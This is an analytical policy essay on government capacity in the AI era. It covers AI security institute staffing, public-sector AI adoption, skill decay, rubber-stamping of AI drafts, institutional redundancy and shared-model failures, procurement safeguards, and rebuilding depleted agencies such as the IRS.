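No civil service can match AI companies' pay, but Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, narrowed the gap by adding a technical allowance to ordinary salaries. In 2025 its most senior researchers could earn £145,000, with about £69,000 in base salary and £76,000 from the allowance. Leading AI companies still paid several times as much, but the institute also offered early access to unreleased models and work that many researchers consider important.

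By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Even paying the highest allowance to a hundred people would have cost £7.6 million, about 12% of the budget. Giving it to all of Britain's half a million civil servants would cost £38 billion. A tax authority that needs thousands of auditors can't copy the institute's methods.

The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work with much less money. It began as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at about $195,000 in 2025, well below what AI companies offered.

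The centre has also struggled to keep its leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials, who would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November the centre was still tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

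Working close to the head of government is not necessarily a problem. The British institute began in 2023 as a taskforce whose chair reported to the prime minister, which probably helped it hire and spend quickly. It also published much of its work, so outsiders could judge whether its findings were sound. If the American centre's staff answer to the White House and it keeps its results secret, nobody outside government can tell whether politics has influenced the results.

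Congress could give the centre more stability. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, and a law can't make experienced researchers stay. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish test results might do more to protect the centre's work.

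### AI adoption as an investment

Agencies that can't hire enough people may be able to use AI to do more with the staff they have. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the American government is falling behind private companies in adopting AI and that the gap will widen. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob blames outdated computer systems, slow purchasing, a lack of technical staff and a culture that punishes failed experiments more than it rewards improvements.

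Vaintrob points out that if AI improves at an accelerating rate, an agency that is always two years behind will fall further behind in ability. This depends on how one measures the gap. If the best systems become twice as capable each year, the agency's systems will always be a quarter as capable as the best, but the absolute difference will double every year. That difference matters more if the agency has to detect what companies are doing with the latest systems. Two-year-old AI may be adequate for answering letters about tax refunds.

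A government that adopts AI too slowly may later have to rush. Vaintrob expects pressure to automate to grow until a crisis forces agencies to act, with little time for testing and less bargaining power over their suppliers. Starting early gives them time to learn on low-risk work. But early adoption is also risky, because the people who control an agency's AI could influence its decisions, and an agency that depends on AI companies may hesitate to regulate them. Vaintrob would therefore invest first in measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as technical staff, better data and simpler purchasing. As insurance, governments could prepare emergency teams of AI experts and backups outside government.

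Many officials already use AI tools that their departments have not provided. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants by Re:State, a British think tank. In the survey, 30% used AI at work, and 59% of those, or about 18% of all respondents, sometimes used tools their department had not provided. The chief AI officer of Britain's tax authority has admitted to being unable to track what its staff were using. Officials who paste case files into a private chatbot may reveal confidential data, and their managers can't check the results or learn from them.

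It is less clear how much time AI saves. In a British trial of Microsoft Copilot, 20,000 officials reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The work and pensions department found a saving of 19 minutes in its own trial, and the business department found no conclusive evidence of higher productivity. If the 26-minute figure were accurate and agencies used all of that time, the saving would equal the work of nearly 1,200 full-time staff. Hill warns that officials may work a little less hard instead, so their department gains nothing.

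Hill compares government adoption of AI to factories' adoption of electric motors, which were on sale in the 1880s but did little for American factories until the 1920s, when managers redesigned the buildings around them. An agency similarly pays for better data, training and tests at the start, and may benefit only after it reorganises its work. Hill would place centrally funded technical teams inside departments, where they could find the most useful applications and receive more money as they showed results. This is one of 20 proposals in Re:State's *The Scaling State*. The paper also cites a government review in which only one in five respondents thought the current funding model supported effective digital investment. Accenture, a consultancy that sells digital services to governments, supported the paper.

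British departments also have trouble buying the best models. Hill notes that the government signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of the three is on the main lists of approved suppliers. The American government, by contrast, secured ChatGPT and Claude for $1 a year per agency and Gemini for 47 cents. Suppliers can't cover their costs at these prices for long, so an agency should decide what it would do at full price before it redesigns its work around one of these systems.

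### Keeping human skill

AI can also damage administrative capacity in ways that take years to show. Suppose an agency has 150 senior caseworkers and ten retire each year. Training a replacement takes eight years and half the trainees leave before they finish, so the agency hires 20 juniors a year. If AI takes over the simple cases, the agency may cut hiring to five a year. For eight years it saves money and has as many senior caseworkers as before. After that, only two or three juniors a year are ready for promotion. Even if the agency then returns to hiring 20 a year, its senior staff will fall from 150 to about 90 before the new recruits are ready.

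The agency might need fewer senior staff by then, because AI may have learned to handle difficult cases too. But it would be relying on that eight years in advance. Keeping ten or twelve junior posts a year would limit the shortage of senior staff if AI still could not handle those cases.

Experienced staff may also lose skill. Sahoo's annual rates of decay had little evidence behind them, but one study measured a decline directly in doctors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths. When experienced doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% in the months afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Reading a live image is also different from judging a tax return,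 so the result may not carry over fully to civil servants.

Officials can maintain their skills by deciding some cases without AI. If a case takes 60 minutes unaided and 20 minutes with AI, handling one case in ten unaided raises the average from 20 to 24 minutes, so the agency gives up a tenth of the time AI would save. The unaided cases also give junior officials experience and let managers compare human decisions with the system's. They should include difficult cases, because the agency will most need human judgement for those.

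### When officials only approve what AI drafts

Even skilled officials may stop using their judgement if accepting an AI system's draft is much easier than checking it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this to imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but depended on others to process the paperwork. In the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs gained power by controlling which reports reached the emperor first. AI systems now likewise select documents and draft recommendations, so an official may remain legally responsible for a decision that the system has largely made.

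Niu also argues that digital administration can hide failures, and tests this with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The study looks at whether a public database recorded at least one AI incident in a country in a given year. Niu finds that a 0.1 rise in a 0-to-1 UN index of online public services is associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. Among countries with incidents, better online services were not associated with fewer of them.

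These regressions are weak evidence. They use only 80 observations, and the margin of error on the main estimate runs from about zero to 20 points. A second method gives a statistically significant result, but it can use only six countries and 48 observations. The UN updates its index every two years, so some of the yearly figures add little new information. The database also includes AI incidents at private companies, which have little to do with how a government runs its online services. Niu acknowledges that the data can't distinguish a government that prevents failures from one that conceals them.

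In the Robodebt scheme, Australia's government used an automated calculation to accuse welfare recipients of owing money, and left them to prove that they didn't. The calculation only averaged annual income, a much cruder method than modern AI. Officials had received warnings about it, but the scheme ran for years before the government accepted that the method was unlawful. Better technology would not have solved that problem, because senior officials did not act on what they knew.

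Niu recommends that AI systems record which documents they left out as well as which they used, and that officials examine the evidence before they can approve an important decision. An agency could also test its reviewers by occasionally giving them drafts with deliberate errors. If they approve 80% of the faulty drafts, human review provides little protection. Managers would have to remove these drafts before they affected anyone, and give reviewers enough time to review properly.

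### Whether more capacity produces better government

More staff and better tools achieve little if officials can't use them. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Pahlka (2024) of the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, argues that sensible laws turn into inflexible rules as they pass down through an agency. For example, American law lets government software teams choose from about 300 security measures, but teams often have to apply all of them because their superiors lack the expertise to judge which ones matter and nobody gets into trouble for demanding too many. This can add months or years to a project and leaves less time to test whether the software is secure.

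Hiring suffers from the same problem. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, then applied for a job there. A personnel officer who did not understand the technical terms in Cable's application rejected it. Cable was advised to sell computers in a shop for a few years and try again. The Pentagon hired Cable only after senior officials intervened several times. These hiring rules grew out of the Pendleton Act's effort to stop favouritism, but they ended up giving an advantage to applicants with contacts inside government.

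Pahlka's evidence is mostly examples like these, so it doesn't show how much capacity the rules waste in total. But some remedies are cheap. The federal government has successfully tried letting experts assess applicants in their own field, which the law already allowed. A staffing audit could also record how many approvals each team needs before it can act. If experts spend half their time on reports and approvals, cutting that to a quarter would give them 50% more time for their actual work, without any new recruits.

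In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist Broughel (2026) doubts that more capable agencies would make better decisions. He argues that AI could help officials produce more rules and more convincing justifications without changing their incentives. AI could also make the information they receive less reliable. American agencies must invite public comments on proposed rules, and a detailed comment used to suggest that its author knew the subject and cared about the outcome, because writing one took a lot of work. Now anyone can produce one with little effort. Even before modern AI, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fabricated. If agencies respond by discounting all comments, people with real knowledge will stop sending them.

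Broughel was responding to the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, who is more hopeful. Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a trap in which government needs experts to manage complex technology, but their expertise makes their decisions hard for outsiders to understand and oversee. Caputo thinks AI could help agencies escape this trap by making their reasoning easier to examine. Broughel objects that the reasons an agency publishes may not be the ones it acted on. In a reply published with Broughel's essay, Caputo suggests that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to oversee agencies directly, which would give officials a reason to improve. But Caputo concedes that greater capability might not bring greater accountability, and that the law will probably have to change too.

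Caputo's answer works best where overseers can compare an agency's claims with independent facts. If Congress uses AI to read only the documents an agency has prepared, it may get only a faster summary of the official justification. For example, a tax office could give legislators an independent measure by auditing a random sample of companies each year and publishing how much unpaid tax it finds. If estimated unpaid tax did not fall after the office hired more auditors and bought better AI, legislators would have good reason to ask what the money had achieved.

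## Building institutional redundancy

Institutional redundancy means having more than one body, supplier or procedure that can perform the same public function. A random audit can show that a tax office is failing, but if the office can't recover quickly, something else has to collect the tax. Redundancy costs money, and it helps only if the backup still works when the original has failed. AI could make the two more likely to fail together, because agencies that look separate may depend on the same few AI suppliers.

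### The case for overlap

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the American political scientist Martin Landau argued that when one part of public administration fails, others should be able to compensate. He disagreed with reformers, who have long treated overlapping agencies as waste. The paper opens with an emergency in which a pilot safely landed an airliner with a faulty rudder by using other features of the aircraft.

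Suppose a benefit claim passes through five offices that each handle 95% of claims correctly. Only 77% of claims come out right, because a mistake in any office spoils the result. If each office had an independent and equally accurate backup to correct its mistakes, about 99% would come out right. Landau saw this kind of redundancy in the US Constitution, with its two legislative chambers, overlapping state and federal powers, and courts that can strike down laws.

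Jonathan Bendor tested the argument on public transport in three American cities in *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980). In the San Francisco Bay Area, one agency ran buses and another ran trains, and they served some of the same passengers. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail agency had mechanical problems and labour disputes. Because the agencies were almost completely independent, trouble in one did not affect the other, and the combined system was more reliable than either agency's service alone.

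In Washington, D.C., the single agency that ran both buses and trains was more reliable than Bendor had expected, mainly because its engineers had chosen conservative technology. But its managers cared most about finishing the new rail system and neglected the buses for several years. Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself had saved money, although cutting bus routes that ran alongside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

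In Minneapolis-St. Paul, two regional agencies proposed rival transport systems. Their dispute gave the state legislature a real choice and time to consider it, and led to a final design that nobody involved had envisaged at the start. The rivalry also became too personal, a problem Bendor thought formal rules could reduce. Three case studies can't establish the general value of overlap between agencies, and the Washington case shows that a cautious design can partly substitute for a second agency. The Bay Area result is probably the most relevant to AI, because it depended on the two agencies having so little in common.

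Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, argue that an organisation with the bare minimum of people and machines can't tolerate errors. After Chrysler stopped keeping a stock of parts, a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. The paper's main example is NASA, which developed alternative designs in parallel for the Moon landings and had independent reviewers check every critical decision. NASA dropped much of this to save money on the space shuttle, and Landau and Chisholm blame that change for the loss of Challenger in 1986. But each joint in Challenger's booster rockets already had a second rubber seal as a backup, and on a cold morning both seals in one joint failed.

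### When backups fail together

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables supposedly independent backups together. In 1989, for example, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the damage drained all three hydraulic systems that moved the plane's controls. The pilots had no training for this because the industry had considered it impossible.

Suppose two agencies each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, they fail together 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Now suppose 30% of each agency's failures have a common cause. Each agency then fails 3% of the time for the shared reason and 7% for reasons of its own, so the joint failure rate is

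3% + 7% × 7% ≈ 3.5%

The table gives the chance that every agency fails at once.

| Share of failures with a common cause | One agency | Two agencies | Three agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 10% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 10% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

When 30% of failures have a cause that affects both of a government's agencies at once, adding a third agency hardly helps. The government would gain more by keeping two agencies and reducing the share of failures with a common cause to 10%.

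The last row might describe a benefits agency that decides claims with an AI model and an appeals body that reviews them with the same model. Suppose each would wrongly reject 10% of valid claims, and the model causes four-fifths of those errors. After an appeal, 8% of valid claimants would still be wrongly denied benefits, compared with 1% if the reviewers were independent. Using a different model for appeals would help, although models trained on similar data may make some of the same mistakes. Bullock and colleagues warn that a model shared by many agencies could make harmful decisions on a scale that local oversight would struggle to handle.

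If two agencies share a cloud supplier, both stop working when it fails. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted otherwise unconnected airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. Buying AI from two companies may not solve this, since both may rent servers from the same cloud company. An agency therefore has to ask its suppliers who their own suppliers are.

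### How extra bodies can make things worse

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains why by comparing guards to aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but each added engine could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each new guard could be working for the terrorists. A government that copies its tax records to three bodies is less likely to lose them, but if each body has a 1% chance of a serious leak every year, the yearly chance of at least one leak rises to about 3%.

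Sagan also argued that people do less when they expect someone else to act, and that organisations take more risks when they feel protected. An official might approve an AI system's decision without reading it because an appeals body exists, while the appeals body assumes the official has read it.

Ghaffarzadegan tested these ideas in a computer simulation in which a government keeps hiring guards until the public feels safe. Security rises at first, then falls before it reaches the desired level, because the government can't supervise the larger force and terrorists infiltrate it. Guards who rely on one another make the problem worse. Taking more risks does not cause a decline by itself, but it leaves the system more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation uses no data on real guards and assumes that the capacity to supervise them never grows. Still, it suggests that a government adding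 backups should also expand supervision. Ghaffarzadegan also cites Yellman, who thinks Sagan exaggerated the dangers of redundancy.

Backups can also interact in unplanned ways. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. AI agents add both speed and complexity. For example, if two agencies' AI systems can each correct the same population register, each might keep reversing the other's corrections until neither agency knows which entry is right.

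*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) uses game theory to examine agencies that decide for themselves how hard to work. Several agencies with the same job can achieve less than one would alone, because each leaves the work to the others. For example, a single agency might find 90% of tax fraud. If a second agency is given the same job and both relax until each finds only 60%, together they find 84%. Two agencies do better than one only if each still finds at least 69%.

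In Ting's model, overlap helps most when the agencies have different goals from the politicians in charge. It helps less if even one agency largely shares the politicians' goals, and it may be unnecessary if the politicians can take the job away from an agency that performs badly. A government with one loyal and competent tax office should therefore probably fund a second payment system before a second tax office.

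Cost limits all of these options. Suppose a payment system has a 10% chance of failing each year, and a failure would cause €500 million of harm. An independent backup that cuts that chance to 1% is worth €45 million a year. If 30% of failures would also disable the backup, it is worth about €32 million, and if 80% would, it is worth less than €10 million. A backup that costs €30 million a year would therefore be worth buying in the first two cases but not in the third.

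Redundancy can also burden citizens and companies. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, found that redundant bureaucracy was associated with higher compliance costs for private contractors in partnerships with the Chinese government. A backup that citizens and companies don't have to deal with until the main system fails avoids most of this burden, unlike two agencies that both require the same form every month.

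### Choosing a backup and testing it

Agencies cannot afford a backup for every function, so they have to start with the ones that cannot stop. They can rank functions by how long each could be out of action before people suffered serious harm. Emergency call lines could be down for only minutes, salary and benefit payments for days or weeks, and audits of multinational companies perhaps for many months.

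The agency then has to find out what the main system and its possible backups have in common. Landau and Chisholm recommend two methods from engineering. The first is to work out how each component could fail and what would happen next. The second is to start from a disaster, such as a month in which nobody receives benefits, and work back through the combinations of faults that could cause it. Landau and Chisholm would give this work to independent experts, because managers tend to overlook the weaknesses in their own plans.

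The dependency that redundant systems share is often something ordinary, such as a login service, a population register or the only two engineers who understand the code. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down more than 600 public systems and destroyed a shared drive of officials' files that had no backup elsewhere. Jones (2025), an engineer at NASA, recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, physically separating systems, and avoiding shared power, control and location. Estonia avoids a shared location by keeping copies of its most important databases in Luxembourg.

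One failure can also cause another. *Redundancy Killers* (1998), an engineering paper, distinguishes such cascades from outside events that disable both systems. If two benefit offices each work at 70% of capacity and one closes, the other has 140% of the work it can handle. A backup therefore needs spare capacity, or a rule about which cases can wait.

The table lists the main types of backup and a suitable drill for each.

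| Backup | Best suited to | What it may share with the main system | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second agency | Work that needs judgement or legal powers, such as investigating companies | AI model, databases, the same minister | It handles the first agency's urgent cases for a day |
| Second supplier | Automated work in large volumes, such as payments | Cloud company, login service, data | It processes a tenth of live cases for a week every quarter |
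| Manual fallback | Small numbers of urgent cases | Electricity, records, staff | Managers switch off the AI and count how many urgent cases officials finish |
| Legal default | Decisions that can follow a simple rule for a while | Banks, last month's data | The agency prepares the default payments and a bank checks the file |

Agencies will often have to combine several kinds of backup. Suppose an agency's AI system decides 5,000 cases a day, and its 60 officials can each decide 20 without it. If the system fails, they can handle 1,200 cases a day, less than a quarter of the total, and only if they have kept up their skills. The agency therefore also needs a list of which cases to decide first and a legal default for the rest.

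A legal default is a rule that applies when nobody makes a decision. For benefits, the default could be to repeat last month's payments. If the correct amount changes for 4% of recipients each month, 96% of existing recipients would receive the correct amount in the first month, but only about 88% would in the third. New claimants would receive nothing under this default, so officials should handle their cases first.

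Defaults can also keep whole agencies open. When Congress fails to approve spending, many American agencies have to suspend much of their work, as they did for 43 days in late 2025. Germany's constitution lets the government keep paying staff and meeting its legal obligations without a new budget, and the country operated this way for most of 2025.

Drills can expose faults, but they can't easily prove that a backup is reliable. A backup that fails one time in ten has a 66% chance of passing four drills in a row. An agency would need to see 29 passes in a row to be 95% confident that a backup's failure rate was below 10%. But a single drill can reveal a backup that doesn't work at all. GitLab, a company that stores software code, accidentally deleted a database in 2017 and found that none of its five backup methods was working reliably. An agency should run a drill after every major change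 to its systems, because a supplier's update can break a backup that worked the month before.

### Putting safeguards in the purchase contract

The best time for an agency to secure a backup is before it buys the main system. *Managing the AI Future* (Aqrawi-Whitcomb, 2026) illustrates this with the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, whose digital payroll programme, MyAccount, serves more than 800,000 civil servants, pensioners and other recipients. The region is an extreme test of reliability because drones and missiles struck it 809 times between February and April 2026. In March, Iranian drones also hit Amazon's cloud facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and Amazon advised customers to move their work out of its Middle East region.

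Aqrawi-Whitcomb imagines the regional government adding AI to MyAccount. A mistaken flag could delay a salary payment even if the system did not have the final say over anyone's salary. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of recipients, 4,000 people would go unpaid until someone corrected the error. Officials might have to correct it with incomplete records, no internet connection, and none of the lawyers and AI auditors that richer governments employ.

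Aqrawi-Whitcomb would therefore require four things in the contract:

- A data sheet that describes the system's data sources and known limitations.
- A log of its decisions, so that auditors can check them later.
- An override procedure that names the people who can pause or reverse a decision.
- A plan for operating when data, connections or staff fall below an acceptable level.

A government can demand these terms while suppliers are competing for the contract, but it has much less leverage afterwards. If moving the payroll to another supplier would cost €20 million, the current supplier could charge almost that much to add an override. The contract should also give the government a usable copy of its own data and require the supplier to take part in drills, because a second supplier could not take over without both.

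Aqrawi-Whitcomb warns that heavy requirements could exclude local firms or produce paperwork that protects nobody, and proposes keeping only those that help officials understand, challenge, pause or safely scale back the system. Enforcement is a harder problem, because a government with few lawyers may be unable to make a foreign supplier keep its promises, especially during a war. Safeguards that officials control themselves, such as a local copy of last month's payroll and a switch that turns off the AI's flags, are then more useful than a right to sue. The Kurdish example is hypothetical, so it shows what could go wrong but not how well the four terms would work.

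### Laws that still work when an agency stalls

An agency can also fail because its leaders don't want it to act. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that American AI policy depends too much on the president and the agencies under presidential control. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, lasted only until the first week of the next administration. The essay borrows the engineering idea of graceful degradation, which means that a system keeps working at a reduced level after part of it fails.

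One example is the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that would protect employees who report dangers from AI even if their company has broken no law. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, but could take the case to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already gives employees of public companies a similar right. This kind of backup costs little because the courts already exist. A hostile department could still hastily reject a complaint just before the deadline, but it would then have to take a public position.

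Asterisk also recommends that Congress have its own technical experts. From 1972 to 1995, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment analysed scientific questions for members of both parties, and senators from both parties have proposed reviving it. Experts inside the legislature protect against a hostile president, but a hostile Congress can still end their funding, as a new majority did with the office.

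State attorneys general could provide another layer of protection because they enforce many of the laws that apply to AI companies, and most answer to their own voters rather than the president. But most lack the staff to examine AI products. Asterisk proposes a federally funded network of technical experts, based at the Federal Trade Commission, to help attorneys general, state regulators and courts. The attorneys general would all lose this help at once if Congress cut the funding or the commission's leaders withdrew the experts. The commission seems like a poor place to base the network because the president can now fire those leaders at will. States could reduce the risk of losing all the experts at once by paying for some of them themselves.

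The essay acknowledges that spreading authority would also slow a future administration with good policies, and that some states would write bad laws. It still considers these drawbacks better than leaving AI policy to one administration.

Vaintrob goes further and plans for a federal government that can no longer do the work at all. Independent auditors could test AI models in its place, with or without official authorisation. Countries such as Britain and the Netherlands could build institutions to govern AI, and safety experts could work directly with AI companies on their internal rules. If the government suddenly needed help, it could borrow outside experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which already allows temporary transfers.

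These backups can replace some public functions much better than others. A private auditor can find a dangerous flaw, but can't fine or tax a company or order it to withdraw a product. A foreign regulator can do these things only in its own market. Auditors also depend on AI companies for access to their models, and sometimes for income, so a company could stop the work of several auditors at once by refusing to cooperate. Outside bodies can therefore preserve useful knowledge for a government that may recover, but they can't take over its legal powers.

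### A state with too much power or too little

Redundancy increases a government's ability to act, which is not always desirable. Bullock and colleagues use the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the state is strong enough to provide services and enforce rules, but society is strong enough to restrain it. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, towards a state that society can't restrain (the "despotic Leviathan") or one too weak to provide services and enforce rules (the "absent Leviathan").

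AI can push a state toward despotism by making laws easier to enforce. Many laws are tolerable partly because officials overlook minor violations. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police often ignore this when people do it, but regulators had the software recalled in 2022. A government that could watch everyone just as closely could punish every small offence. If one AI system made decisions that thousands of officials used to make, the few people who controlled it would control all of those decisions.

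Whether spreading capacity across several bodies helps depends on the rule that connects them. Suppose two independent bodies each fail to act 10% of the time when they should, and act 10% of the time when they shouldn't.

| Rule | Fails to act when it should | Acts when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two bodies can act | 1% | 19% |
| Both bodies must agree | 19% | 1% |
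| Two of three bodies must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

When two bodies hold the same power, letting either act alone makes the state less likely to fail to act, but makes abuse more likely. Requiring both to agree reduces abuse, but the state may then fail to act when it should. A government could therefore choose a rule for each function. Either of two systems should be able to pay a pension, because a missed payment does more harm than an occasional mistaken one. Two bodies should have to agree before the state freezes someone's bank account or searches their messages. Requiring two out of three bodies to agree reduces both risks, but it means paying for a third body.

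These figures all assume independence, which is harder to achieve against abuse than against accidents. If the same president appoints the heads of both bodies, or both rely on the same AI model, two approvals may protect little better than one. Reviewers may also leave the checking to each other, as in Ting's model. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes a similar problem in the separation of powers, where each branch examines only some proposals and a bad law occasionally passes without anyone examining it closely. At least one approval should come from a person who has examined the evidence and can refuse without losing their job.

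Spreading capacity across agencies is less useful against the absent Leviathan, because the danger there is that private companies become more capable than every public body. It could even make matters worse. If a government has 20 AI specialists and needs eight to test an advanced model properly, one agency employing all of them could run two tests at a time, while four agencies with five specialists each could not run any on their own.

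## Rebuilding capacity after it has declined

A government that has lost its experts can outsource only part of their work. It eventually has to rebuild its agencies, probably with less money and fewer experienced people than before.

### Why late reform is hard

New auditors learn mostly from experienced ones. An agency that has lost many senior staff therefore has more recruits to train and fewer people to train them. Senior staff also know things nobody wrote down, such as which company's accounts need closer checking, or why an old payment program handles one group of pensioners differently.

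The next obstacle is the upfront cost. Suppose a new auditor costs €100,000 a year, brings in nothing for two years, and then brings in €500,000 a year. Hiring 1,000 of them costs €200 million before they collect anything. They repay that within the third year, but a finance minister who has to cut this year's deficit may still refuse to hire them.

Public trust may have fallen too. People who have waited a year for a tax refund will probably doubt that a new tax would pay for better services. Good candidates may avoid an agency that has recently dismissed its staff.

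### How long the staff take to recover

Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff and normally loses 7% of them a year, hiring 700 people to replace them. Then it suddenly loses 2,500. It raises hiring to 1,200 a year, the most it can manage, until it is back to 10,000. The table assumes that the people who left had the usual mix of experience.

| | Total staff | Staff with at least five years' service |
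|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Just after the loss | 7,500 | 5,200 |
| After 1 year | 8,200 | 5,200 |
| After 2 years | 8,800 | 5,200 |
| After 4 years | 9,900 | 5,200 |
| After 5 years | 10,000 | 5,200 |
| After 7 years | 10,000 | 6,100 |
| After 10 years | 10,000 | 7,000 |

Headcount recovers in the fifth year, but the number of experienced staff doesn't begin to rise until the sixth, when the first recruits complete five years of service, and takes ten years to recover fully. If all 2,500 leavers had been experienced, the number of experienced staff would have dropped to about 4,500 at first, but would still have recovered in the tenth year.

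Faster hiring also reduces how much work the agency can do at first. If each recruit takes up half of an experienced colleague's time for a year, training occupies the equivalent of 600 experienced people, up from 350. The number left for other work falls by about 30%, from about 6,650 to 4,600, although the agency lost only 25% of its staff.

Whether and when headcount recovers depends heavily on how many people keep leaving. If 10% leave each year, it recovers in the eighth year, and if 12% leave, it never quite recovers. It would also never quite recover if the agency kept hiring its usual 700 people a year, because that only replaces the usual departures.

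### Capability traps

Some agencies can adopt reforms for decades without getting better at their work. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews call this a capability trap and, in *Capability Traps?*, try to explain why it happens so often in developing countries. Agencies copy the laws, strategies and organisation charts of successful ones because donors and ministers reward visible reform, whether or not services improve.

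Reformers also expect too much of weak agencies too soon. Pritchett and colleagues call this premature load bearing and argue that the strain can weaken an agency or even cause it to collapse. Suppose a tax office can carry out 1,000 thorough audits a year and a new law requires 2,000. The auditors halve the time they spend on each case and miss most of the complicated tax avoidance, but the office reports that it has met its target. After a few years, new auditors have learned only the shortcuts, and companies know how little the office checks.

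*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) estimates that countries like Haiti or Liberia will need many decades to reach India's capability and millennia to reach Singapore's. Such estimates depend on how slowly countries have improved in the past. For example, a country that gains a hundredth of a point a year on a ten-point scale needs 500 years to gain five points. But a country can improve much faster, as South Korea did when it built a highly capable state within a few decades of the Korean War.

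A rich country whose tax office has declined starts in a much better position than Haiti because it still has its laws, most of its records, and former officials who could return. Haiti's timeline of millennia therefore doesn't apply to it. But the warning about overloading weak agencies still applies, because a government that has waited too long will be tempted to give a depleted tax office several new AI taxes at once.

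### How organisations forget

Aircraft factories provide some of the best measurements of lost know-how, because manufacturers record how much work goes into each plane. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. The hours of work per plane fell as Lockheed gained experience, but rose again when it cut production in the mid-1970s. Benkard modelled experience as a stock that grows with each plane and shrinks over time:

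E(t+1) = δE(t) + q(t)

E is experience, q is the number of planes built in a month, and δ is the fraction of experience that survives the month. Benkard estimates δ at about 0.96, so roughly 39% of existing experience disappears within a year. A factory that built nothing for two years would keep only about 37% of its experience.

Other economists doubt that workers forget so quickly. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a study of costs before and after strikes at the makers of the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80. Costs rose slightly around the strikes but soon returned to normal. Managers had replaced the strikers on the production line, so much of the knowledge stayed in the factory while the workers were away.

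The two findings may be compatible. After a strike, the same workers return to supervisors who have kept building planes, whereas a manufacturer that cuts production may lose both workers and supervisors. Benkard's 39% figure is too specific to aircraft to apply to a tax office, where cases are less alike and laws and manuals record part of the knowledge. But the strike study suggests that an agency can recover fairly quickly if it keeps its supervisors, even if many other staff leave.

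### The American tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has declined, rebuilt and declined again since 2010. Politicians chose to cut its staff for reasons that had little to do with AI, so its history is evidence about rebuilding state capacity, not about whether AI erodes it.

Federal News Network's *IRS workforce surpasses 100,000 employees, but faces ‘war of attrition’ retaining staff* (2025) reports that the IRS had around 100,000 employees in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and shrank considerably in the 2010s as Congress cut its budget. The number of revenue agents, who audit the more complicated returns, fell by 19%, from 11,648 to 9,451, between fiscal years 2010 and 2013, according to Procedurally Taxing's *TIGTA Releases Report Detailing Compliance Trends*.

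In August 2022 Congress gave the IRS about $79.4 billion to spend by 2031, in addition to its ordinary budget, which was $12.3 billion in 2024. The agency grew from nearly 90,000 employees to more than 100,000 in fiscal year 2024, reaching a target it had set for 2027. An agency can therefore rebuild its headcount quickly when it has the money.

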